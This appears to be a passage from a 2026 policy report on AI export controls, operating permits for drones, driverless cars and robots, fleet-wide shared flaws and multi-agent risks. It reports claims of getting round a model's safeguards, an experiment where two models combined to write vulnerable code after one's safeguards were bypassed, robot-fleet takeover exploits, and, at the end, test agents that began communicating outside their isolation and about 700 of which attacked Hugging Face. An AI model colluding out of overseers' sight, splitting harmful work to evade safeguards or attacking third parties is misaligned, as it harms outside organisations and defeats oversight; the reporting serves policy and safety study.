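Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Another American company had told senior officials that researchers could get round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the government had described only a narrow trick, asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it was right, attackers could simply use a competitor's model and the order made nobody safer.

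A second letter on 26 June, covering only Mythos 5, exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure could therefore use Mythos again, while the public still couldn't use Fable. The government had created its own access tier, open only to selected organisations.

The department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* lists what Anthropic had promised in return:

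- to look for security risks in the models and deal with them;
- to work with the government on standards and release procedures for these and future models;
- to report malicious activity.

In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) reported on 1 July that Fable was available again worldwide. However, according to Cybersecurity News (2026), the department reserved the right to bring back the requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

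### Whether online access is an export

Sending a drone abroad is clearly an export, but when a person in Toronto types a question into Fable, they receive an answer while the model's weights stay on a server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software on a remote server is not an export if the user doesn't receive the software's source code or the technology behind it. Mayer Brown notes that industry relied widely on those opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website after the June letters.

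The letter to Anthropic departed from them by treating access through a network as a transfer. It also treated the model itself as a controlled item. A January 2025 rule had covered only model weights, and the government never enforced it. To count as controlled "technology", a model would have to be information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name such an item.

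The department's security argument is stronger than its legal one. A foreign intelligence service that wants attack code doesn't need the weights if it can query the model online, and the old opinions predate models that write such code. One legal ground in the letter was the risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave this concern some factual basis, but found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

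#### The bill in Congress

U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would give the government clearer authority over remote access. It covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary finds that such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate sent it to its banking committee. Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access* reports that the bill had not cleared the Senate by mid-November.

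Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That isn't conclusive, because legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about existing powers. But the bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, told Congress that the existing controls on physical exports do not apply to remote access. The bill would also leave part of the Anthropic dispute open, because it regulates remote access to items already under American jurisdiction without settling whether an AI model is such an item.

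#### The lawsuit

A court might have answered both questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order went beyond the export control statute. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The withdrawal of the order ended the case without a ruling, so a supplier that receives a similar letter would have no precedent to rely on.

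#### The November rule on rented chips

BIS took a more cautious legal route on 16 November 2026, when it restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. Shipping a chip across a border is an export by any definition, so by licensing shipments rather than online sessions, BIS did not have to settle whether online access is also an export.

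The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives it as about 330 of NVIDIA's more advanced chips. The figures agree if the more advanced chips are a little over twice as fast as the H100. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together.

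Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the rule takes effect on 19 November. Data centres that already serve such customers would then have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Singh also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented capacity abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026.

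The rule is badly suited to robot models. The 256 chips behind GR00T N1.7 would fall below the limit even if they were the newer type. A Chinese robotics company could rent that many chips from a foreign data centre without triggering the licence requirement, provided the centre had few other such customers. The rule also does not cover foreigners who send requests to an American robot model. In the United States, those requests remain subject to the old advisory opinions, the supplier's own tiers and possibly another letter.

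### Who should choose the customers

On the day of the second letter, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new generation of models to a small group of partners. It had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but he did not like the idea of "the government picking the customers".

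His objection has force. There were no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so a company left off the list couldn't know what to change. Officials could favour politically connected firms without anyone being able to prove it. A short national list also leaves out foreign defenders, even though hospitals and power stations abroad run the same flawed software.

Vetting lets a supplier help people who are responding to an attack without giving the same help to everyone. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio as saying that Hugging Face's staff could not use frontier models while responding to the attack on their company in July. Goller credits Daybreak Blue with fixing that problem.

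A government may also know things a supplier can't find out, such as that a respectable-looking company works for a foreign intelligence service. And it can bind every supplier at once, so a refused customer can't go to a competitor. The June order lacked that advantage because it named only one company.

Selection by private companies is hardly more open. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed. It is better for the law to set the criteria and provide an appeal, and for suppliers to apply the criteria to individual customers. Anthropic asked for something close to this in June, when it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

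### What carries over to robots

Developers of robot models have used cruder access tiers. In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics, which produces a robot's movements, and Gemini Robotics-ER, which reasons about objects and space. It opened the reasoning model to selected "trusted testers", including the robot makers Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics. In June it offered testers a movement model that runs on the robot without a network connection. By September 2025 developers in general could use a newer reasoning model online, but only selected partners could use the newest movement model.

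In these arrangements, access depended on the customer and the model. Google's announcements set no lower access tier for heavy or fast machines. Movement models do not work on every machine, but that is an engineering limit rather than a safety rule. The open-weight models from NVIDIA and Physical Intelligence have no tiers.

Daybreak does not cover robots either, but one of its requirements could be adapted to them. To get access, an individual needs a hardware security key that proves with a signature which model of key it is. A robot's control computer could prove the robot's model in the same way. The supplier could then give a light indoor robot more freedom than a 60-kilogram outdoor one, even if the same customer owned both.

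Daybreak's switches would also work for robots. A hotel with twelve robots could turn on a higher tier for one robot and one job, and leave the others at the standard tier.

A much bigger problem is that the supplier may not see what makes a request dangerous. When someone asks for attack code, the dangerous product is in the answer, where screening software can read it. But when a robot's operator types "take the box from the van to the people at the north gate", the supplier sees only that sentence and perhaps a photograph. The danger depends on whether the box contains, say, lunch or a bomb. The operator also chooses which pictures to send, and could send old footage of an empty warehouse. A signature from the robot would let the supplier detect a false claim about the machine, but not find out what is in the box.

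Daybreak's ban on building access into products would exclude much of the robot trade. A robot maker typically adds a model to its machines and sells them to hotels, farms or police forces. The model's supplier knows the maker but may never deal with the people who give the robot orders. The supplier would have to let the maker vet those customers, then check that the maker was vetting them properly. A DNA firm faces the same difficulty when it takes an order from a cloud laboratory.

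Physical harm also leaves less time to react. Anthropic's plan for Fable accepted that some attacks would succeed and relied on catching them before they spread. That is reasonable when a criminal needs many requests to complete an attack, but a robot may need only one harmful instruction to cause harm. The supplier therefore has to check instructions before the robot moves, which is practical for the planner but not for the fast model below it.

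Cutting off access can itself be dangerous. When Anthropic switched off its models in June, customers lost a service, but if those models had been directing machines, drones might have been in the air and robots might have been carrying heavy loads down stairs. The supplier and the operator need to agree beforehand what each machine will do when the model stops responding, and to test that behavior.

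## Permits to operate drones, driverless vehicles and robots

A supplier and an operator can agree on what a robot should do when its model stops responding. An aviation or road authority can refuse to let the robot run until the authority has seen that plan. An operating permit covers a particular use, including the place, the crew and the emergency procedures, so the authority can ask for more evidence where a failure could hurt more people. European drone regulators apply this principle using a set of tables.

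### One delivery flight under the European drone rules

The EU sorts drone flights into open, specific and certified categories. Flights in the open category, broadly those within the pilot's sight and below 120 metres with a drone under 25 kilograms, need no permission in advance. Most commercial flights beyond the pilot's sight fall into the middle, specific category and need an authorisation from a national aviation authority. The rules for the certified category resemble those for crewed aviation.

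Applicants usually work through the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, includes the current edition, SORA 2.5, in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The target in SORA 2.5 is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. EASA (2025) kept SORA 2.0 in force when it adopted SORA 2.5, and national authorities manage the change themselves. For example, Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025) set 31 March 2026 as the last day for new applications under SORA 2.0.

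Take a delivery drone with several rotors that is 1.8 metres across, weighs 15 kilograms and has a top speed of 30 metres per second. It flies at 100 metres over a town of houses and small blocks of flats, out of its pilot's sight. The operator first looks up the ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size, its speed and the number of people below. These are the columns for smaller drones:

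| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 (forests, large farms) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 (small farms) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 (homes on large plots) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 (suburbs) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 (city centres) | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Each step up the scale means roughly ten times as many people in the path of a crash. The delivery drone is in the middle column, so the town flight starts in class 6 and the same flight over small farms starts in class 4.

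The operator must count people in a strip around the route as well as those directly below it. EASA gives formulas for the strip's width. For a drone cruising at 20 metres per second, the operator allows 7 metres for errors in position and mapping, 20 metres for a one-second reaction and about 20 metres to stop. The operator then adds a buffer about as wide as the greatest height the drone might reach, which is 136 metres in this example. The strip extends just over 180 metres to each side of the planned flight area, and its most crowded part determines the class.

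For the air risk class, Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, publishes a flowchart. Below 500 feet in uncontrolled airspace away from airports, it gives class c over urban areas and class b over rural ones, on a scale from a (almost no crewed aircraft) to d. The two classes together determine one of six assurance levels:

| Air class | Final ground class 2 or lower | Ground 3 | Ground 4 | Ground 5 | Ground 6 | Ground 7 |
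|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

Before using this table, the town operator can subtract one ground class by declaring that most people below will be indoors and that the drone weighs under 25 kilograms. The farmland operator can't, because there are few buildings to shelter anyone. The results are:

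| | Over the town | Over farmland |
|---|---|---|
| Final ground class | 5 | 4 |
| Air class | c | b |
| Assurance level | IV | III |
| Who vouches for the drone's design | EASA, in a verification report | The designer, in a signed statement |
| Ability to avoid other aircraft | Medium | Low |
| The 17 safety objectives | 4 high, 13 medium | 1 high, 9 medium, 6 low, 1 not required |

The safety objectives cover areas such as maintenance, crew training, radio links and bad weather. At the low grade, the operator generally only has to declare that it meets an objective. At the medium grade, the operator usually has to supply or point to evidence, and at the high grade, the authority or a body it appoints checks the claim. Both flights need the high grade for operating procedures, so somebody independent has to examine the checklists and flight tests even for the farmland route.

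Without the declaration about shelter, the town flight would be in ground class 6 and level V, and the drone would need a type certificate, the kind of design approval that airliners have. EASA has reason to accept the claim, since a review of time-use studies found that people generally spend at most 10 percent of their time outdoors. But the authority doesn't have to check the declaration before the flight, and a yearly average is a poor estimate of how many people are outdoors on a market day.

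If the designer can show that a parachute reduces the risk to people by about 90 percent, the operator lowers the ground class by one more. The farmland flight then falls to level II, where no objective needs the high grade and only one needs medium. The town flight stays at level IV because of its air class. To reach level III, its operator would also have to lower the air class to b, for example by posting observers along the route to watch the sky.

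The choice of population map can also change the level. The drone operator FlyingBasket found that finer maps can inflate the density and raise the level unnecessarily, according to Egis, a consultancy. Suppose a block of flats houses 100 people on one hectare. A map with one-hectare squares would show 10,000 people per square kilometre, which would push the town flight to level V even if the density of the town as a whole is far below 5,000. EASA tells operators to smooth such maps, using 200-metre squares for flights at this height.

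SORA has a more serious gap when it is applied to fleets. Its safety target is a rate per flight hour, so it doesn't limit the number of drones. If each drone flies 2,000 hours a year, a fleet of 100 could meet the target with almost one death every five years, and a fleet of 5,000 with almost ten deaths a year. Negligence law has the same gap. SORA covers several drones flying at once, but it only recommends that operators look for common-mode failures, in which one fault makes many machines fail in the same way. EASA has left collisions between two drones to a future edition of SORA.

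### California's three steps to a driverless taxi

California asks a company to build up evidence on the road. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three separate permits:

| Permit | What the company may do | What it must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Test on public roads with a trained person at the wheel | Earlier tests under controlled conditions, a training programme, $5 million of insurance or similar cover |
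| Driverless testing | Test with nobody in the driver's seat | A link to a remote operator, a plan for dealing with police and firefighters, notice to local authorities, a declaration of where the car can drive itself |
| Deployment | Offer the cars for public use | Test results, a crash data recorder, declarations on cybersecurity and federal vehicle standards |

A taxi service also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers and charge fares. Companies testing autonomous vehicles must report collisions to the DMV within ten days.

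Much of this evidence comes from the company, and the department doesn't give the car a driving test. A revision it proposed in 2025 would require at least 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars. That is enough to reveal a system that brakes for shadows, but far too little to measure how often it kills people. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers do. The early permits therefore work mainly by keeping the number of cars small while their faults are being found.

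The main test of the system came on 2 October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked but struck her, wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It called the cars unsafe for public operation and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, saying the company had not shown officials the dragging at their first meeting.

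Lawyers from Quinn Emanuel, whom Cruise had hired to investigate, gave a somewhat more favorable account in January 2024. They found that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video but had connection problems and didn't mention the dragging aloud. Either way, the DMV depended on Cruise to describe what its car had done.

The DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise's driverless permits, while American export investigators usually need four to five years to close a case. The DMV knew who ran the cars, where they were and which permits to withdraw. It could also return Cruise to a safer stage, in which the company could still test with drivers.

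A state's permit rules also apply only within its borders. In December 2016 California cancelled the registrations of 16 Uber cars because the company was testing them without a permit, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which had invited it. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. California's rules might not have prevented her death, since the car had a safety driver who wasn't watching the road, but Uber's move to Arizona removed any chance that they would.

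### Two permissions in Britain

California's DMV issues self-driving vehicle permits to the "manufacturer", which can be a company that adds a self-driving system to someone else's car. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates the vehicle and the business that runs it separately.

The government first authorises the vehicle, which must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The safety principles aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A named company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives while the authorisation lasts. If nobody on board will be responsible for the vehicle during a journey, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with problems. The operator must show that it is reputable, financially sound and able to do the job. Taxi and bus services can also apply for a passenger permit.

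If two taxi firms run the same model of car and its software misjudges cyclists, the government can suspend the vehicle's authorisation and stop both fleets. The government can also withdraw one firm's licence, for example if it leaves its control room empty at night, while the other firm keeps operating. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties when someone dies or is seriously injured. California's dispute with Cruise shows why regulators need companies to disclose safety information accurately.

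Dividing responsibility between maker and operator would suit robots well, since the two are usually different companies. But responsibility for some accidents would be unclear. If a car stops at a junction and signals for help, and the operator responds two minutes late, each company can blame the other for any resulting accident. Nobody knows yet how British officials will handle such cases, because the government is aiming to have the full scheme in place only in the second half of 2027.

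### How many machines one person may run

In the United States, Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulation for drones up to 55 pounds, forbids anyone to fly more than one drone at a time without a waiver. Flights beyond the pilot's sight generally need an individual waiver too, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The applicant has to describe how it will keep the operation safe, and the FAA can attach conditions.

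Light shows are the most visible use of the waivers for multiple drones. One pilot supervises hundreds of small drones that follow preprogrammed paths. In December 2024, drones at a show in Orlando left their planned paths, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. The National Transportation Safety Board traced the accident to errors the crew made in aligning the show and loading its settings, and the FAA suspended the company's waiver. These errors affected the paths of many drones at once, so the supervising pilot was of little help.

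The FAA has also made exceptions for heavier drones. In 2024 it allowed Hylio, a Texas company, to have one pilot fly three crop-spraying drones at once, each weighing up to 165 pounds. Case-by-case permission lets the agency learn from a small number of operations, but it is slow and gives other companies little idea of what they need to show to get approval.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, which would replace most of these waivers. Flights would stay at or below 400 feet and start from places with controlled access, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. Responsibility would shift from the individual pilot to an authorised organisation, which National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* calls a new regulatory philosophy.

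The proposal has two tiers. With a permit, a delivery company could have up to 100 drones active at a time, and a surveying or farming company could have up to 25. A company that wanted more would need a certificate, which would bring closer FAA oversight and require a formal system for finding and reducing risks. Neither tier sets the number of drones each person can oversee. The company would appoint a supervisor for the whole operation and flight coordinators who could step in when the automation needed help. The Transportation Security Administration, which already vets applicants for a Part 107 pilot certificate, would run background checks on people in key posts at these companies.

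The FAA missed a presidential deadline of 1 February for the final rule, according to DroneXL (2026), which attributes the delay to a dispute over right of way. The proposal would make some crewed aircraft yield to drones, reversing the usual order. The agency sent its final text to the White House for review on 10 July, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the text was still there on 3 December, four days before a deadline set by law. The text wasn't public when the review began, so the fleet limits may differ from those in the proposal.

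The FAA says its test programme BEYOND has informed the rule. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations* reports more than 48,000 flights beyond the pilot's sight in the first phase. Even if each lasted half an hour, they would total about 24,000 hours. That much flying is useful for finding common faults, but it can't show whether drones would meet a target like Europe's one death per million hours.

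Permission to fly drones in groups is also less useful if the operator can't buy them. The Federal Communications Commission has proposed banning the import and marketing of foreign "military-grade" drones, including swarming drones, according to Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones* (2026). One agency could therefore make fleets easier to run while the other makes them harder to equip.

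Driverless cars show why it is hard to choose a fixed ratio of machines to people. Cruise said in 2023 that its cars got remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If 20 cars each independently need help 3 percent of the time, two or more will need it at once about 12 percent of the time. That may be acceptable if a waiting car can stop safely.

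If an authority sets the ratio of remote staff to machines from an ordinary day's figures, the ratio will be wrong when one event affects the whole fleet. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and many cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sent requests for confirmation at about the same time. Waymo said the backlog delayed its answers and added to congestion. The authority should ask the operator to show what the fleet does when every machine requests help and nobody answers.

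### Robots on the ground

A robot inside a hotel or factory usually needs no operating permit in the EU. The maker shows before sale that the design meets safety rules, and the employer is then responsible for using it safely. Public pavements are regulated more like roads, and some cities limit robots there directly. San Francisco's 2017 ordinance set an unusually strict fleet limit of three test robots per company and nine in the whole city. The robots could travel at no more than 3 miles per hour, with a person within 30 feet.

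European product law is changing in several steps:

| Date | Law | Effect on robot makers |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Amendment to the AI Act | Postpones the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act | A robot that talks to people must make clear that it is an AI system, unless that is obvious |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Makers must report security flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours |
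| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive | For products sold from then on, makers are liable for defective software, including updates under their control |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Replaces the machinery rules of 2006 |

The amendment to the AI Act took effect six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. A robot sold in December 2026 therefore still comes under machinery rules written twenty years ago.

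The new Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess any machine that relies on self-evolving machine learning for a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping. Makers can certify most other robots themselves. A humanoid that uses a learned model to walk and grasp but conventional electronics for its emergency stop may not need the outside assessment. This makes some engineering sense, because a reliable stop protects people from many of the model's mistakes. But a stop gives less protection with a two-legged robot, which can fall on someone when its power is cut.

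#### Certified once, updated every month

The certificate describes the robot as sold. Under the Machinery Regulation, a later software change counts as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't plan for it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk in a way that requires new protective measures. Whoever makes the change then takes on the manufacturer's legal duties and has to reassess the machine. If a hotel replaced the model in its robots with an open one that made them move twice as fast, it could legally become their manufacturer without realising it.

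However, nobody inspects the robot at that moment. The regulation requires machines to keep a record of safety software versions for five years, which helps investigators after an accident. It also lets makers describe future updates in the original assessment, so that installing them doesn't count as a substantial modification. This is sensible for a security patch but hard to justify for a new model whose behaviour the maker couldn't have predicted.

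Drone permits handle this somewhat better. At every assurance level, EASA expects operators to have procedures for checking periodically that the drone still matches its authorised configuration. But an operator can confirm that the drone has the approved software version without knowing whether that version is safe. Testing takes time, and EASA cites 3,000 hours of test flights as suitable for level III. Under a standard statistical rule, *n* hours without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour, so 3,000 hours without a failure would imply a rate below about one in 1,000 hours.

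At level IV, EASA's objective is less than one loss of control per 10,000 hours. Demonstrating that by the same rule would take 30,000 hours without a failure, or 37.5 days for a fleet of 100 machines running eight hours a day. If the maker released a new model every month, it would replace each version before finishing the test. Simulation can shorten the testing, and a maker can keep the safety controls separate so that most updates don't affect them. Otherwise the authority has to choose between slower updates and weaker evidence.

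### Accidents and deliberate misuse

Permits are well suited to preventing accidents because the operator and the authority mostly want the same thing. A delivery company doesn't want its drone to land on a customer, and it will lose its business if it hides too many failures. Officials can set conditions, learn from reports and withdraw permission from a company they can locate. Even in the Cruise case, which was a severe test of this arrangement, the cars were off the road about three weeks after the accident.

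An attacker has no such reason to cooperate. EASA excludes security from SORA, along with drones that carry weapons or explosives. The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* excludes cargo that could seriously endanger other people in an accident. Other laws deal with those cases. So the delivery drone over the town gets level IV however well its operator protects the fleet's passwords, unless the national authority adds its own requirements.

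An honest permit holder can also lose control of its machines to a thief or a disloyal employee. The permit may then help the attacker, because neighbours and police are used to seeing the company's drones. Background checks like those in the Part 108 proposal could stop some insiders, but not an employee with no criminal record or an intruder using someone else's account. Geofencing, which keeps a machine out of set areas, can limit the damage only if the attacker can't switch it off.

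Most attackers would never apply for a permit. In November 2024 American prosecutors charged a man with planning to fly explosives into an electricity substation in Nashville. The FBI caught him through informants and undercover agents, who supplied the supposed explosives. Aviation permits played no visible part in the case, and a more demanding application form probably would not have helped.

Permits can still make an attack easier to spot. Where every lawful drone must broadcast its identity, a requirement known as Remote ID, police have a reason to act against a drone that isn't broadcasting before it reaches a crowd. They need receivers nearby and enough time to act, and a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers a kilometre in 50 seconds.

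A larger attack offers more opportunities to intervene. Someone who wants a hundred coordinated machines probably has to buy them, house them and obtain software to run them. If dealers and fleet software companies had to check permits before a sale, an attacker could still forge an identity, build up the fleet slowly from second-hand machines or write the software himself, but each of these takes time and gives others more chances to notice.

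## What changes when many agents act together

A hundred coordinated machines can belong to several companies, with no attacker involved. Suppose a clinic needs a blood sample from a patient across town. The clinic's AI agent gives the job to a courier firm's agent, which hires one company's drone for the river crossing and another company's pavement robot for the last street. An hour later the courier's agent picks two different companies because they are cheaper. The drone operator has an authorisation and the robot operator has a city permit, but nobody holds a licence for the combined journey, and it isn't clear which office would issue one.

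A licence normally names one holder, one item and one use. In an agent network, several AI agents exchange messages or delegate tasks and together direct machines. Such a network can have several owners, its members can change hourly, and one agent may reword a task for another. Officials therefore have to define what they are licensing before they can decide whether to allow it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks of AI agents carry risks that tests of single agents can't reveal, and that developers still test each system in isolation. These networks were rare at the time and mostly ran in controlled places such as automated warehouses, so the paper draws much of its evidence from small experiments.

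### Four gaps between single licences

Robots and other AI systems that are each permitted can together do something nobody would have permitted. Two pavement robots that each meet a city's width limit can stop side by side and block a fire exit. In a laboratory, one program might plan experiments, another might predict how new molecules behave, and a machine might make them. All three have ordinary uses, but Hammond and colleagues warn that together they could design dangerous compounds far beyond what any one of them could design alone.

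The best measurement of this effect comes from a software experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, in which researchers asked two language models for deliberately vulnerable computer code. Each model alone succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, but together they succeeded 43 percent of the time. The stronger model did the difficult parts that looked harmless, and the weaker one, whose safeguards the researchers had bypassed, did the rest. An examiner who tested either model alone on this task would have seen little risk.

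Delegation makes it hard to say who is responsible. Suppose a hospital manager tells an AI agent to clear a corridor. The agent asks a cleaning firm's agent to remove loose objects, and the firm's robot wheels away an oxygen cylinder that a patient needs. The manager never mentioned the cylinder, and the firm did what the hospital's agent asked.

Small changes can add up when a message passes through a chain of agents. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles for different audiences, then answer factual questions about them. Correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. This is a poor estimate of how well current agents pass on orders, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and the prompts asked for changes of style. But it shows that a chain can lose a good deal of meaning even without any attempt to mislead.

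The law may leave the hospital patient with nobody to sue. Hammond and colleagues point out that the developer and the user may both escape liability if neither should have expected the harm. Courts can use joint and several liability to let a victim claim the full sum from any one of several parties at fault, who then divide the cost among themselves, but this doesn't help if the court finds nobody at fault.

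One possible remedy is to establish who has the right to order an action before delegating it to an agent. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) proposes this for companies and extends it to robots. It includes a method for measuring how far a company's real chain of authority differs from the official one, but Shariff has not yet tested that method. The framework is also designed for use within one organisation, whereas the hospital's order passed between two.

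Machines can also coordinate in ways that nobody authorised. *How to break a robot* (2026), an opinion paper from the investment firm Activant Capital, describes a fleet of vehicles whose routing software blocked roads in Atlanta without being programmed to do so or hacked, though nobody was hurt. The paper claims that nobody could have certified this behaviour safe beforehand. That goes too far, because a simulation of the whole fleet on a street map might reveal a traffic jam that a test of one vehicle would not.

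One flaw can affect every machine that runs the same software, whoever owns it. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the Unitree attack of September 2025, which could spread from robot to robot, worked on four of the company's models. Unitree said it had fixed most of the reported problems, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). It is unclear how far such an infection would spread. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* reports that a researcher who later found new flaws in one of these models tested the spread on only two robots in the same room.

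A flaw in a central service can expose robots at any distance from the attacker. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported that a fault in Unitree's cloud service let them take over any of its G1 humanoids connected to the internet. Robots that run on the same AI model can also share that model's weaknesses. Perlo and colleagues warn that a misleading scene or instruction may get past safeguards that check only pictures or only language.

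### Why a limit per machine misses the shared flaw

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robots, each has a 0.1 percent chance of a serious fault in a year. If the faults are independent, the chance that no robot fails that year is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one fails is about 63 percent. The chance that all 1,000 fail is 0.001 to the power of 1,000, which is practically zero.

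Now suppose that the only danger is a flaw in software that all the robots run, with a 0.1 percent chance of showing up in a given year. Each robot is as likely to fail as before, but now either all of them fail or none do.

| | Independent faults | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given robot fails | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | About 63% | 0.1% |
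| Chance of ten or more failures | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

A rule that caps each robot's risk at 0.1 percent a year treats these fleets as equal. So does a target expressed as a rate per hour, like the one for European drones. This matters a great deal if a city's emergency services can handle ten runaway robots but not a thousand, and hardly at all if the faults only break lamps.

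The fleet with the shared flaw will usually have the better record too. Over ten years, the independent fleet would have about ten failures, and an inspector might well ask for improvements. The fleet with the shared flaw has a 99 percent chance of having no failures in that time. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of safety when all the machines run the same software.

Real fleets have both independent and shared faults. Suppose a tenth of each robot's risk comes from a shared flaw. The expected number of failures is still about one a year, but the whole fleet would fail about once in 10,000 years. In any given year, that is roughly 900 times as likely as ten or more failures in a fleet whose faults are all independent.

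One response is to run half the robots on one program and half on another. If each program has an independent 0.1 percent chance of a flaw, the chance that the entire fleet fails drops to one in a million, but the chance of losing at least half of it doubles to about one in 500. The split is therefore worthwhile only if losing 1,000 robots at once is more than twice as bad as losing 500, which is probably true for a fleet that carries medicines around a hospital.

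Hammond and colleagues also recommend diversity, but give reasons not to expect too much from it. A few similar models may end up running most agents, and developers train those models on much of the same data, so two suppliers' programs may share a weakness.

Different programs can also get in each other's way. In a simulated test, Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, then had an ambulance approach from behind. The two versions chose conflicting moves and blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without that training. The models chose moves from written descriptions of the road, so the result is only weak evidence about real cars. Because the conflict came from the rules the models had learned, a common traffic rule would probably prevent most of it.

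Releasing updates gradually, which Hammond and colleagues also suggest, has fewer drawbacks. If an update makes robots fall over on wet floors, the operator finds out from the first 50 machines instead of all 1,000. Gradual release is much less useful against a flaw that stays hidden until an attacker exploits it, because by then the whole fleet may have the update.

### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

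In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents. Each was supposed to work alone, and many had tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible. Two staff members from the research organisation METR and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had begun to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

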